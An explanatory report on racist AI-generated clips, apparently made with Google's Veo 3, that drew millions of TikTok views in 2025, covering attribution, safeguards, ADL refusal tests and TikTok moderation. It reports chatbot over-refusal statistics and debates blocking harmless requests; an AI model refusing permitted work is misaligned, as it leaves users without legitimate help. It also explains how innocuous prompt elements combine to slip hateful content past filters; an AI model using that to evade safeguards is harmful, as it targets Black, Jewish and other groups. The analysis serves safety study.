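# Racist AI-generated videos made with Google's Veo 3 on TikTok in 2025

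## What did Media Matters find on TikTok?

In mid-2025, short AI-generated videos built on racist and antisemitic stereotypes drew millions of views on TikTok. They came to wider notice on 1 July, when the American watchdog Media Matters for America published a report by Abbie Richards, who studies misinformation on the platform. Richards (2025), in *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views*, described two dozen of the clips and linked them, with some hedging, to Veo 3, a video generator that Google had released six weeks before. ("Slop" is slang for cheap AI-generated content that people turn out in bulk to attract views.)

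Veo 3, which Google released on 20 May 2025, generates videos from written prompts. Its predecessor, Veo 2, made silent footage, but Veo 3 added sound. *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools* (Collins, 2025) gives traffic noise, birdsong and dialogue between characters as examples. Google's *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful* advertised that a simple text prompt would produce the picture, background noise and speech together. Veo 3 clips ran for eight seconds at most. In many of the TikTok clips, a spoken punchline carries the insult.

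At first, only business customers and American subscribers to Google's top plan, AI Ultra, could use Veo 3. Ultra cost $249 a month, according to TIME's *Google’s Veo 3 Can Make Deepfakes of Riots, Election Fraud, Conflict* (2025). By 30 May, Google was selling Ultra in 73 countries and giving subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan a pack of ten trial videos, according to its *We’re bringing Veo 3 to more countries, and to more users* (2025). The pack did not refill, 9to5Google (2025) noted. The model Richards called "publicly accessible" was therefore open to anyone with a paid plan or a trial.

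Media Matters is a progressive non-profit that monitors American media, especially conservative outlets. Its politics probably influence which stories it pursues, and a sceptical reader has good reason to ask how it chose its examples. Its politics are less relevant to whether the clips existed, since Richards described them one by one, quoted their dialogue and showed footage.

### The clips and their targets

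Fourteen of the 24 clips single out Black people. They most often depict Black Americans as monkeys or apes, an old caricature. In one clip the animals overrun a restaurant in Atlanta (over 600,000 views), and in another they overrun the cabin of a budget airline (835,300). Other clips also link Black people to crime. In one, a monkey flees a crashed car after a police chase (5.3 million), and in another, a monkey in a pink wig and long pink nails chats about a new warrant for its arrest (4 million). A clip on the theme of absent Black fathers shows a monkey running off when a woman announces her pregnancy (373,900). Fried chicken and watermelon, both part of a long-standing American stereotype of Black people, appear repeatedly.

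The most-watched clip, with 14.2 million views, shows two white police officers eating doughnuts when one announces that he has spotted a Black person and starts shooting. In another clip, with 2.1 million views, an officer fishes for a Black woman using a watermelon as bait.

Richards found fewer clips about other groups. In one, an Asian man offers diners cat and dog meat (206,900 views). In another, a South Asian man runs screaming from a shower head and a bar of soap (1.2 million views). A third shows Orthodox Jewish men tumbling down a hill after a piece of gold (no view count given). In a fourth, a man at a riot waves a Mexican flag and says he is wrecking the country he does not want to leave (45,500 views). Several clips present violence against protesters as a joke, including one in which a truck drives through a crowd (90,000 views).

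Two clips depict historical atrocities. In one, a prisoner in a Nazi concentration camp films a cheerful video diary in front of the crematorium chimney (1 million views). In the other, a rider in Ku Klux Klan robes chases a Black man (no view count given).

Richards gave no total. The table adds up the individual figures, with the concentration-camp clip under Jews and the Klan clip under Black people.

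| Target | Clips described | Clips with a view count | Combined views | Most-viewed clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 14 | 12 | 29.64 million | 14.2 million |
| Asian and South Asian people | 3 | 2 | 1.41 million | 1.2 million |
| Jews | 2 | 1 | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Immigrants and protesters | 5 | 4 | 0.22 million | 90,000 |
| All | 24 | 19 | 32.27 million | 14.2 million |

### What 32 million views amount to

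The doughnut clip accounts for 44% of the total views, and the top three clips for 73%. If Richards had missed the doughnut clip, the total would have been 18 million. The mean is about 1.7 million views per clip, but only four of the 19 clips exceed it, and the median is 383,300.

Seven of the clips had at least a million views each, which supports the phrase "millions of views" in the report's title. That phrase applies mainly to the anti-Black clips, which had 92% of the counted views. The four counted clips about immigrants and protesters had about 222,000 views in total.

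The total doesn't measure how many people watched, because each play counts as a view and one person can watch many clips or the same clip many times. Some viewers will also have watched in disgust. The counts changed over time, and Richards warned that a compilation video accompanying the article showed older counts that did not match the final text. Five of the clips have no count, so 32 million is a minimum even for this set.

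A bigger gap is the lack of evidence on prevalence. Richards did not explain how she searched, how many videos she looked at or why she chose these. She did not draw her examples by a fixed rule from a defined pool of videos. Hand-picked examples are good evidence that such clips existed and that some spread widely, but they can't show how many there were or what share of TikTok's AI videos were racist. A writer looking for striking cases will also tend to find the viral ones first.

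Richards quoted several comments to show that viewers understood and endorsed the message. One, under the airline clip, joked that even AI was tired of Black people and had over 2,000 likes. The comments show that some viewers got the point and enjoyed it, but they are weak evidence about the audience as a whole, because the clip had 835,300 views, or about 400 for every like on that comment.

### Did the clips come from Veo 3?

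Richards was right to say only that the clips were "seemingly" made with Veo 3. Each clip was no more than eight seconds long or was made up of segments that short. Each also had at least one of three signs: a "Veo" label in the corner; hashtags, captions or usernames that mentioned Veo 3 or AI; or visible errors such as gibberish text, distortions or objects that defied physics.

That test is loose, because a six-second clip with garbled shop signs and a hashtag about AI would pass it even if nothing in the clip pointed to Google. Visual errors suggest that a clip was made with AI, but they don't show which company's AI was used. Eight seconds is a normal length for a TikTok clip. It is suggestive that no clip in the set ran longer, but the pattern would mean little if Richards had used that limit to select the clips. Richards did not state how many of the 24 clips carried the corner label.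 Some press coverage dropped the hedge. CTech's *How Google’s Veo 3 became a weapon for racist propaganda on TikTok* presented the clips as Veo 3's work without qualification.

Dialogue in many of the clips is another clue that supports Richards's conclusion, though she did not list it. TIME noted that earlier generators such as OpenAI's Sora could not produce dialogue, but someone could have dubbed a silent clip.

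The corner label is the best of the visible signs, but a missing label proves little. Veo 3 launched without one. After TIME made a series of test clips of invented news events and showed them to Google, the company said it would start adding a visible watermark. The mark arrived on 30 May, but not on videos that Ultra subscribers made in Flow, Google's filmmaking tool. Google also said on its Flow help page that Pro users' videos carried the mark and Ultra users' videos did not. TIME found the mark very small and easy to crop out. A clip without it could date from the model's first ten days, come from an Ultra subscriber in Flow, or have been cropped in an editing app.

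A visible Veo logo doesn't prove that Veo made a clip, either. Annie Lab's *False*, a fact check of a viral clip of a motorcyclist falling into a flooded pothole, pointed out that anyone can add the logo to authentic footage. Captions and hashtags are even weaker evidence. In the weeks after Veo 3's launch, some TikTok users passed off real recordings as AI for fun. The Decoder's *TikTok users pretend to be AI videos* described how the indie band Kongos labelled a clip of its own live performance as AI-generated. But a clip of monkeys rampaging through a restaurant is clearly not real footage, so the question is which generator made it. There is little apparent reason to add a Veo logo to another company's output, so Veo 3 probably made the racist clips that carried the logo.

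Google has a better test, which uses software to detect SynthID, an invisible watermark in everything its generative models produce. Veo 3's videos have contained it since the model launched. According to Android Central's *Gemini can now tell you whether a video was generated*, Google designed SynthID to survive cropping, filters, compression and changes of frame rate, so it should also survive the edits that remove a corner logo.

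Annie Lab attributed the pothole clip carefully, starting with the logo and then looking for other evidence. A reverse image search returned Google's notice that the image was "Made with Google AI". The fact-checkers traced the clip to a TikTok post of 13 June by a self-described AI content producer, who credited Veo 3 in the caption. Then, as early testers of Google's SynthID Detector, they ran a screen capture of the video through it and found the watermark.

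Richards reported no such check, and in July 2025 most people could not have run one. Google had announced the Detector on the day it launched Veo 3 but opened it only to selected testers. On 18 December 2025, according to PPC Land, Google began letting users of its Gemini app upload a video of up to 90 seconds and ask whether Google's AI had made it. The full Detector opened to everyone on 7 October 2026, when Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a standalone site. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reported that it also reads the watermarks of companies such as OpenAI and NVIDIA. Anyone who saved copies of the 2025 clips can now test them. Finding Google's watermark in a clip would be strong evidence that Google's AI made it. But Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains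 public access and covers 4 companies*, stressed that finding no watermark does not prove a file is human-made, because a generator outside the scheme leaves no SynthID.

Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini* described a setting, new in August 2026, that lets users turn off the visible watermark except in countries whose laws require one. SynthID stays on regardless.

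The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, later had the same trouble with attribution when it looked into racist AI videos on TikTok in the autumn of 2025. It saw what appeared to be a Veo watermark on five of the videos it reviewed, but in most cases could not tell which tool the makers had used (TBIJ, 2025).

### Bigfoot

Three of the clips that Richards described star Bigfoot, the hairy ape-man of North American folklore. In one he catches a migrant for the Border Patrol, in another he drives into a crowd of protesters, and in the Klan clip he is the robed rider. Bigfoot was one of the most popular characters in AI video in June 2025, which helps explain why he appears in these clips, though most videos of him were harmless.

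The Bigfoot vlog trend began on 25 May, five days after Veo 3's release, when the TikTok account @bigfootvlogs posted a clip of Bigfoot introducing himself to a selfie camera. The clip gained over 676,400 likes in a month, according to *AI Vlogs*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture. Imitators added a Yeti, and soon the two characters were sharing channels and going on adventures together. Know Your Meme's *What Are The 'AI Bigfoot And Yeti Vlogs'* (2025) quoted a fan who ranked them among the best things on the app. It is also hard to tell which tool made some of these videos, because the first account did not name its tool, though many later accounts credited Veo 3 or Flow.

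The Bigfoot videos were part of a craze for AI "vlogs", or video diaries, in which biblical figures or *Star Wars* stormtroopers talk to the camera about their day. The concentration-camp clip uses the same format. TikTok users already knew the joke, which may help explain why such a grim clip got a million views.

The "Bigfoot Baddie" clips are racist versions of the Bigfoot vlog. ("Baddie" is slang for a confident, glamorous woman.) They show a female Bigfoot, in effect a gorilla, with a blonde wig, acrylic nails, false lashes and a glittery crop top, addressing her followers in an exaggerated imitation of Black women's speech. The Root's *New AI TikTok Trend Has Gorillas Posing as Black Women* connected the clips to one of the oldest anti-Black insults and named Veo 3 as the tool, without explaining the basis for that. The monkey in the pink wig, from the clip with four million views that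 Richards filed under crime, is nearly the same character.

Some clips went viral individually, but pages that posted them also built regular audiences. The TikTok page Femalebigfoot had nearly 200,000 followers and over two million likes, according to The Root. A page on Instagram posted new clips daily. In November 2025, Word In Black (2025), a collaboration of Black-owned newspapers, reported that such pages had hundreds of thousands of followers across the two platforms. The Root found many women in the comments torn between offence and amusement. One asked why the makers had made the character Black, and another wrote that she had been sad for a minute and then laughed.

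## Why did Google's safeguards not stop the clips from being made?

Google's safety policies for Veo cover hate speech, so any racist clip made with Veo 3 got past several safeguards. *Veo*, Google's technical report on Veo 3, lists the precautions the company took before release, from cleaning the training data to a final review.

### Precautions before release

Google filtered the training videos for safety and removed unsafe captions, the descriptions used to train the model to connect words with pictures. This keeps some hateful material out of the model, but it can't prevent users from combining harmless elements in a hateful way. For example, a model trained on ordinary videos of monkeys and restaurants can generate a video of a restaurant full of monkeys.

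Google then tested the model. During development, an automated classifier (software that sorts content into categories) checked Veo's responses to test sets designed to provoke violent, hateful or sexual output for policy violations. A separate team ran further tests with material that it kept separate from the developers'. Google also used red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model break its rules. The testers looked for harmful stereotypes, among other failures. Before launch, the Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reviewed the results.

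Google reported that its measures "effectively reduced" violations and that it had fixed specific problems before launch. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much hateful video still got through in Google's tests.

### Filters on prompts and videos

Once Veo 3 was on sale, the main barrier was a set of safety filters. Google Cloud, the division that sells Veo to developers, says in its documentation that filters check each prompt, including any uploaded image or video. They also check the finished videos, so a customer who asks for four clips and receives three can infer that a filter blocked the other.

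A customer whose request is blocked may receive a numerical code for the reason. The codes cover a dozen categories, including hate, violence, toxic content, sexual content, dangerous content, children and celebrities. Google Cloud explains the hate category only as "hate-related content", so it is unclear whether the category covers an animal caricature. The documentation is undated and may have been written after the clips were made. It also applies to the developer platform, where customers can configure some filters. The makers of the TikTok clips more likely used the Gemini app or Flow, which may have had different settings in June 2025.

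### Harmless parts that add up to a harmful clip

The most likely explanation is that many of the clips contained nothing a filter would recognise as hateful. The clip of a restaurant overrun by monkeys, for example, shows no Black people, and a prompt for it would not need to mention them or use a slur. The racial meaning comes from the fried chicken and watermelon and from a caption that places the scene in Atlanta, a city with a large Black population.

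Google knew that a harmless prompt can become harmful when paired with a particular video. Its technical report gives the example of a prompt for a picture of a pig paired with a video of a person from a marginalised group. For that reason, Google's classifier examined text and video together. But Google described the classifier as a development tool that gave its engineers quick feedback, and did not say whether the filters in the finished product worked the same way.

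A filter in Veo 3 would miss a caption that the user added later in TikTok. Users probably did this often, because Google found that Veo 3 was poor at producing text, which gave anyone who wanted a legible caption good reason to add it themselves.

This kind of harm is hard for software to recognise. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on a new set of 1,630 captioned images in which any harm came only from the combination of picture and words. The models labelled each image harmful or benign and were scored by macro-F1, which averages performance on the two labels. Random guessing would score about 50. The six open models scored between 46 and 67, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.

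Saha and colleagues tested general-purpose models on still images, so their scores don't measure Google's filters. The open models usually described the picture and the words correctly but often failed to connect them. Their average score rose by 17.5 points when the researchers told them to describe each part before judging the whole. These results suggest that a filter could read both the picture and the text and still miss what they mean together.

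This explanation is an inference, since neither the users' prompts nor Google's filter logs are public. It also explains only some of the clips. Seven of the 14 anti-Black clips that Media Matters described use monkeys or apes, and those seven account for 42% of the group's counted views. In the most-watched clip, a police officer says he has seen a Black person, then opens fire. In another, a Black woman crawls towards a watermelon on a fishing line. In both, the offence is in the video itself, so a filter that checked the finished picture and sound would have had enough information to catch it. Google has not explained whether its output filters take speech into account.

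### What Veo 3 refused and what it made

TIME's tests soon after the launch suggest that Veo 3's filters responded more to names and subjects than to how viewers would understand a clip. The filters blocked many of the magazine's prompts, especially those about migrants or violence. Veo 3 generally would not generate recognisable public figures such as Donald Trump and Elon Musk. It also would not generate a fictional hurricane, on the grounds that people might think the footage was real and panic.

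When TIME tested Veo 3, the model produced clips of a Pakistani crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple and an election worker shredding ballots. It also made a clip of police in Liverpool surrounding a crashed car as a Black driver got out. Days earlier, a car had driven into a crowd in that city, and police had quickly announced that the driver was white to head off racist rumours about migrants. A filter without access to that news would have detected only an arrest after a crash. TIME was testing for misinformation rather than racist caricature, and it did not publish a refusal rate.

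For *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tried 50 prompts on four video generators between 11 August and 6 October 2025 and counted the refusals. It tested Veo 3 through Gemini, two versions of OpenAI's Sora, and Hedra's Character-3. Some prompts openly used the phrases or symbols of extremist groups, while others used coded references to Holocaust denial or conspiracy theories.

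| Tool | Prompts refused | Refusal rate | Share not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 30 | 60% | 40% |
| Veo 3 | 10 | 20% | 80% |
| Hedra Character-3 | 2 | 4% | 96% |
| Sora 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

ADL's press release, *New AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic and Hateful Content* (2025), led with the finding that the tools produced such content "at least 40% of the time". That is the figure for Sora 2, which produced it least often. Across all four tools, 158 of the 200 attempts (79%) were not refused, so Veo 3 was about average.

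The 80% can't serve as a success rate for anti-Black requests, because ADL wrote the prompts to probe for weaknesses and most were antisemitic or extremist. The videos also varied in how closely they matched the prompts, so some accepted prompts did not produce the hateful scene the analysts had in mind. The test began six weeks after the Media Matters article, and Google could have changed its filters in the meantime. Sora 2 had an advantage because ADL had shared several prompts with OpenAI after testing Sora earlier in the year, and Sora 2 refused those.

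Still, obscure code words can't explain all the failures. Veo 3, Sora 1 and Hedra all made a video based on the blood libel, the medieval myth that Jews drink the blood of others in rituals, from a prompt that spelled out the scene, including both the group and the accusation. ADL argued that basic red teaming on antisemitic stereotypes should have caught this, which seems right because the myth is so well documented.

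The Jewish news agency JNS sought comment from Google, OpenAI and Hedra for its article *Despite safeguards, AI video tools produce Jew-hatred, violent content, ADL says*. It printed no reply from Google or OpenAI. Hedra's chief executive, Michael Lingelbach, condemned antisemitism and said the company bans people who try to get around its safeguards.

*AssurAI* (2025), a Korean study, found that Google's earlier model, Veo 2, rarely produced extremely unsafe videos. But the researchers judged each video by a single representative frame. Veo 2's videos were also silent, so the study couldn't have detected a spoken punchline.

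### Newer models

Later evidence about Veo 3 points to the same weakness with implicit hate. In *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors antisemitism online, traced a sarcastic meme about Jewish entitlement that began in comment sections. From July 2025, users turned the meme into videos with Veo 3, and others posted those videos in comments to mock victims of antisemitic attacks. CyberWell partly blamed AI companies' policies for often defining harmful content broadly without specifying which groups they protect. It collected posts rather than testing prompts, so its work can't show how often Veo 3 refused such requests.

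In March 2026, after ADL's test, OpenAI discontinued Sora, which had scored best. Google's lineup has also changed. Google DeepMind's product page, *Veo 3.1*, presents that version as the company's leading Veo model and lists a newer family, Gemini Omni, which can edit videos as well as make them.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists familiar safeguards, including red teaming, a safety review before release, filters on the finished product and the SynthID watermark. Google DeepMind also added automated red teaming, in which software searches for weaknesses on a larger scale than human testers can. The card reports no results for hate speech, and no outside group appears to have repeated ADL's test on Veo 3.1 or Gemini Omni, so it is not known whether Google has fixed the problem.

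### The cost of refusing more

Google could have blocked more requests. Its technical report notes that a model that refused every request would break no rules but be useless, and says Google develops Veo "to maximize adherence to a user's request". That aim conflicts with caution whenever a request is ambiguous, such as one for monkeys in a restaurant.

Most requests for videos of monkeys are presumably not racist. Suppose that one in 1,000 is, and that a filter catches 90% of the racist requests while wrongly blocking 5% of the others. It would then block about 55 harmless requests for every racist one. These numbers are invented, but any filter that looks for something rare has this problem. Saha and colleagues found a version of it in their test, where GPT-5.5 did best because it was the only model that reliably classified benign pairs as benign.

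Filters can also wrongly block videos on important subjects. A film-maker may need a Klan rider for a drama about civil rights, and a teacher may want to show a concentration camp. When the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested chatbots for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the models refused on average 34% of requests for critical flyers and poems about places with restrictive governments, compared with 14% for places with permissive ones. Those requests were for text, but a video filter that avoided controversy could refuse dissidents' requests in the same way.

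Google's customers have complained that its tools refuse harmless prompts. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Omni video editing instantly rejects harmless prompts in Flow and Gemini app*, one user wrote that Gemini Omni had refused to put him in an astronaut suit in a video from his phone. A few complaints don't show how common such errors are, and this refusal may have come from a rule about editing real people rather than a hate filter.

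Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told JNS that AI companies should do more about illegal content, but that "hate" and "extremism" are too broad to serve as baselines for moderation. His objection has some force because Google Cloud's category descriptions are too vague for users to know in advance what is allowed.

ADL reported no results for harmless prompts, so its test doesn't show how much less useful a stricter filter would make a video generator. Sora 2 may have been better at recognising hate, or it may have refused more prompts of every kind. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), a test of generators that make video from an image and a text prompt, found a trade-off between safety and quality. It also found that commercial models produced less unsafe content than open ones, and attributed this to their guardrails.

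Refusing to generate the blood libel video, or the one in which an officer shoots a Black person as a joke, would have affected very few legitimate users, so the worry about over-blocking is a poor excuse for allowing them. It is a good reason to be careful about blocking ambiguous animal clips.

### Did the stereotypes come from the users or the model?

Some posters presented the racism as the AI's own idea. One, who posted the airline clip, wrote that it was AI's answer when asked about the average experience with that airline. Another, who posted the clip of the monkey fleeing a pregnant woman, wondered what AI was trying to say. The joke depends on viewers believing that a neutral request produced the monkeys.

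Veo 3 has to fill in whatever a short prompt leaves out, and Google found that it makes some choices about race unprompted. When Google generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions, the people in them tended to have lighter skin if the prompt did not specify race. In smaller tests, Google also found "spuriously correlated" terms, words that led the model to show particular demographic groups for no good reason. Google did not name the words or the groups, so the finding can't confirm the posters' story.

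Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, measured links of this kind in 3,660 videos from Sora. They did not test Veo. Many of their videos showed a face against a plain grey background, and others illustrated pleasant words such as "love" or unpleasant ones such as "filth". An image-analysis model called CLIP converted each video into a list of numbers, with similar videos getting similar numbers. For each face, the researchers took its average similarity to the pleasant videos and subtracted its average similarity to the unpleasant ones. They then compared the groups with this formula:

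d = (mean score of group X − mean score of group Y) / standard deviation of all scores

The effect size (d) between white and Black Americans was 1.13, with the white faces closer to the pleasant videos. A d above 0.8 counts as large. The effect size was 1.41 between white and Black men, while white and Black women did not differ significantly. Some of the gap may come from CLIP, which can have associations of its own, though the method's scores closely matched human ratings across ten categories of image (r = 0.91).

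Sun and colleagues also tried adding an instruction against bias to prompts for occupations and awards. This shifted the results towards Black people and women, regardless of which way the results had leaned before. The shift helped with engineers but strengthened the association of janitors and postal workers with Black people. A developer that adds such an instruction to every prompt could therefore reinforce some stereotypes while weakening others.

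The users probably asked for the monkeys. A bias like Sora's might lead a generator to show a Black man when someone asks for a looter, but it is much less likely to fill an airline cabin with monkeys when someone asks for an ordinary flight. The model may have added accents or gestures that sharpened the caricature. Google warned in its technical report that video can exaggerate movement and gesture in ways that reinforce bias. Running the same neutral prompt a few hundred times and counting how many videos showed monkeys would have tested the posters' story, but Media Matters reported no such trial.

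## Why did the clips spread despite TikTok's rules, and how did the companies respond?

TikTok's rules banned much of what Media Matters found. But TikTok publishes a video unless its software detects a problem, and software has trouble detecting racism in a joke that depends on viewers knowing what the monkeys stand for. The clips probably gained most of their views before a moderator recognised them as racist.

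### What TikTok removes and what it only declines to recommend

TikTok's rules in June 2025, which dated from the previous year, banned hate speech, including "explicit or implicit content that attacks a protected group", meaning people who share a trait such as race or religion (TikTok, 2024). Videos that demeaned a group indirectly could stay on the platform, but TikTok might keep them out of the For You feed, the stream of recommended videos where clips usually go viral. *Google's Veo 3 AI is generating racist TikToks* (Gülen, 2025) quoted a related promise not to recommend videos that contain negative stereotypes about people with a protected trait.

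TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's attorney general, includes a more detailed edition of the rules. That edition took effect on 13 September 2025, over ten weeks after the Media Matters article. The table applies it to the clips, so it shows roughly what TikTok allows and prohibits, not what its moderators decided in June.

| Content | TikTok's policy | Likely example |
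|---|---|---|
| Comparing people to animals | Remove | Monkeys standing in for Black diners |
| Portraying a protected group as criminals | Remove | The monkey with a new arrest warrant |
| Denying or minimising a historical atrocity | Remove | The cheerful concentration-camp diary |
| Showing people or symbols linked to hateful organisations | Remove | The Klan rider |
| Stereotypes that may demean a protected group | Keep out of the For You feed and restrict to adults | The man offering cat and dog meat |

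TikTok makes exceptions for fiction, art and satire of hateful acts or ideologies. Fiction and art that promote hate are not covered, so calling a clip a comedy sketch would not necessarily exempt it.

The animal clips are the hardest to classify under TikTok's rules. A moderator who misses the racial meaning has no reason to act. One who sees a stereotype might only keep the clip out of recommendations, but one who sees a comparison of Black people to animals should remove it.

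### How a clip gains views before TikTok removes it

Before publishing a video, TikTok uses software to check its images, audio, title and description. If the software finds nothing wrong, TikTok publishes the video. If the software flags a possible violation, TikTok either sends the video to a moderator or, when a violation is highly likely, removes it automatically. TikTok uses automatic removal mainly for clear-cut violations such as nudity, and lists hate speech among the subjects that need a person to judge the context.

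TikTok's image-recognition models look for objects such as weapons and hate symbols, and a clip of a monkey in an airline cabin contains neither. Other software checks for copies of videos that have already broken the rules, which helps against reposts but probably less against newly generated clips.

TikTok recommends videos partly based on their popularity and each user's past activity. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025), Beatriz Lopes Buarque of the London School of Economics explained that watching a video to the end can be enough for the algorithm to recommend more like it. Even someone watching in disbelief can easily finish an eight-second clip.

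TikTok users may also be slightly more likely to share AI videos. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research group AI Forensics, found that users shared them about 1.15 times as often as other videos. The researchers also noted that the For You feed often promotes accounts with few followers, so a new page can reach a large audience with one popular video.

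After publication, a video returns to moderators mainly when a user reports it or when TikTok's software sends it for another check because it has many views. TikTok had already described the popularity check on its website in 2024, but wrote only that it "may" send popular videos for review and gave no threshold. The doughnut clip reached 14.2 million views, so the check either never happened, came very late or ended with a moderator leaving the clip up.

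When TikTok removes a video, it does not always ban the account that posted it. Each violation earns a strike that expires after 90 days, and TikTok bans an account that collects enough strikes under the same policy. A severe violation, such as promoting violence, can bring an immediate ban. An account that posts milder material can therefore reach large audiences with several videos before it is banned. Videos that TikTok stops recommending but does not remove can still gain views from followers and shared links.

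### What TikTok and Google said

Neither Google nor TikTok immediately replied to The Verge for its article *Racist videos made with AI are going viral on TikTok*. TikTok spokesperson Ariane de Selliers later told The Verge that the company had removed the accounts named in the Media Matters article, "many of which were already banned" before publication. Gülen reproduced the statement.

If TikTok had already banned many of the accounts, as it said, it had caught part of the problem without help from the press. But it did not say how many it had banned, when it banned them or whether these clips were the reason.

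The most important missing figure is how many views the clips got before the bans. Veo 3 was six weeks old when the article appeared, so any clip made with it had been online for six weeks at most. TikTok's statement would be true whether it banned an account after one day or after 40. The clips were evidently up long enough for Richards to record seven with at least a million views each. To show how well enforcement worked, TikTok would need to publish each clip's posting date, removal date and views at removal, along with the share of views that came from the For You feed.

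In October 2025, a Google spokesperson told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the company had clear policies on the use of its AI products and that its tools would keep getting better at reflecting them. In December, Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business — and a political tool* (2025) reported that a spokesperson had pointed to Google's use policy, which prohibits hate speech, incitement to violence and misinformation.

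As reported, those replies restated policy but did not address particular clips or mention action against the users who made them. They also neither confirmed nor denied that Veo 3 had made the clips, although Google was better placed than anyone to check for its SynthID watermark.

Google also owns YouTube, so it is responsible for both the generator and the platform there. The Verge found some of the same clips on YouTube, with fewer views. 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot* described a channel called Woman Shot A.I, which opened on 20 June 2025 and posted 27 videos. The channel had over 1,000 subscribers and more than 175,000 views. YouTube removed it after 404 Media asked for comment.

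That channel was about violence against women rather than race, and its audience was tiny compared with the TikTok clips' audience. But moderators needed no cultural knowledge to understand its videos, which showed women being shot in the head. The channel's name described the contents, and each clip carried a visible Veo mark. YouTube's failure to act sooner is therefore harder to excuse than a failure to recognize a racist joke about monkeys.

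### Racist videos as a source of income

Similar videos were still spreading on TikTok three months after the Media Matters article. On 16 October 2025, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on a set of racist AI videos with almost 8.5 million views. Many showed violence against migrants in small boats, whose arrival is a major political issue in Britain. The most popular, with nearly 4 million views, showed a white man with a megaphone telling South Asian people in a boat that they could enter only if they promised to wear deodorant. In another, with almost half a million views, soldiers on a beach fired at a dinghy.

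TikTok removed 23 videos after the Bureau contacted it, and permanently banned several accounts. Like the Media Matters clips, these figures do not show how common such videos were.

The Bureau found 11 accounts that had posted racist AI videos in the previous five months and had active listings on TikTok Shop, the app's online store. As affiliates, these accounts could earn a commission, usually up to 20%, on each sale of another seller's goods. The racist videos brought in viewers who might then buy something, though the goods generally had nothing to do with the videos. The account that posted the beach shooting video sold iPhone accessories and walkie-talkies, and the one behind the deodorant video sold energy drinks and air-fryer liners.

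TikTok told the Bureau that three of the accounts had made sales, but did not give amounts. At a 20% commission, a £10 phone case would earn the poster £2, so a viral clip may not earn much. But clips cost little to make, and even small commissions could add up for someone who posts many clips.

Some accounts also made money through CapCut, a video editor owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance that pays users for popular templates. Others sold online courses on how to go viral. The Bureau also found shops, not counted among the 11 accounts, that sold anti-immigrant merchandise. One had sold more than 200 T-shirts and hoodies with an anti-immigrant slogan for almost £3,500 in total.

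Posters can also earn money directly from TikTok and other platforms, which Axios noted let users earn revenue based on interactions. Angry comments may therefore be worth as much to a poster as friendly ones. Rianna Walcott of the Black Communication and Technology Lab called the racist videos "outrage farming" and said the content need not be interesting or accurate as long as people watch it.

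Accounts that specialise in AI content were already common in June 2025. Stanusch and colleagues traced 121 of 140 AI videos on TikTok (86%) to what they called "agentic AI accounts", which they believe automate some or all of their production. They put an account in this group if its ten latest posts were all AI-made, but a person working without automation could also meet that test. Losing an account may matter little to someone who can produce clips this easily, although TikTok prohibits opening a new account to get around a ban.

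TikTok banned around 20 more accounts in 2026 after an investigation by the BBC and Riddance, according to the OECD's *TikTok and Instagram Ban Accounts for Unlabeled, Exploitative AI-Generated Black Female Avatars* (2026). The accounts used sexualised and often stereotyped AI-generated Black women to promote explicit content. Journalists can find only the videos that TikTok has missed, and those it removes promptly rarely make the news, so this case doesn't show that TikTok acts only when journalists contact it.

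### How TikTok arrives at 99%

TikTok also told the Bureau that it removes 99% of violating content before a user reports it. The calculation is:

proactive rate = videos removed before a user report / all videos removed

TikTok's proactive rate leaves out videos that it never removes. Suppose users post 1,000 racist videos, and TikTok removes 99 that it finds itself and one that someone reports. Its proactive rate is 99%, even though 900 of the videos are still up.

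The rate also doesn't account for how many people watched a video before TikTok removed it. A removal after 5 million views still counts as proactive if nobody had reported the video. TikTok partly addresses this problem by publishing that over 96% of the content its automated systems removed in 2024 had no views. But that figure also counts videos rather than views, so a clip with 14 million views has the same weight as one that nobody saw.

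ARY News' *TikTok shares latest Q2 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* reported that TikTok removed 189.6 million videos worldwide from April to June 2025, when the clips began to spread. That was about 0.7% of all uploads. TikTok detected 99.1% of the removed videos proactively, and users reported the other 0.9%, or 1.7 million videos, first. TikTok removed 94.4% within 24 hours. If that share applies to all the removals, more than 10 million videos stayed up for longer than a day.

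These totals combine every kind of violation, including ones that software can detect easily. TikTok's proactive rate for hate speech in Europe was somewhat lower, at 96.3% in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. Users reported the other 3.7% of the removed content first, about four times the worldwide share for all violations in the spring. The comparison is rough because the regions and periods differ, but it fits TikTok's view that hate speech requires more judgement. In the same six months, EU users sent TikTok 56,549 reports of illegal hate speech, covering 30,128 separate items.

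TikTok's separate rule against violent and hateful organisations would probably cover the Klan rider. TikTok's *Combatting extremism and radicalisation* (2025) gave a proactive rate of 98.9% for that rule in the first half of 2025, with over 6.5 million videos removed. This rate has the same limitation, because nobody outside TikTok knows how many such videos stayed up.

Even if TikTok's 99% figure is accurate, it provides almost no information about the share of all views that went to hateful videos. That share would be a more useful measure, and moderators could estimate it by checking a random sample by hand.

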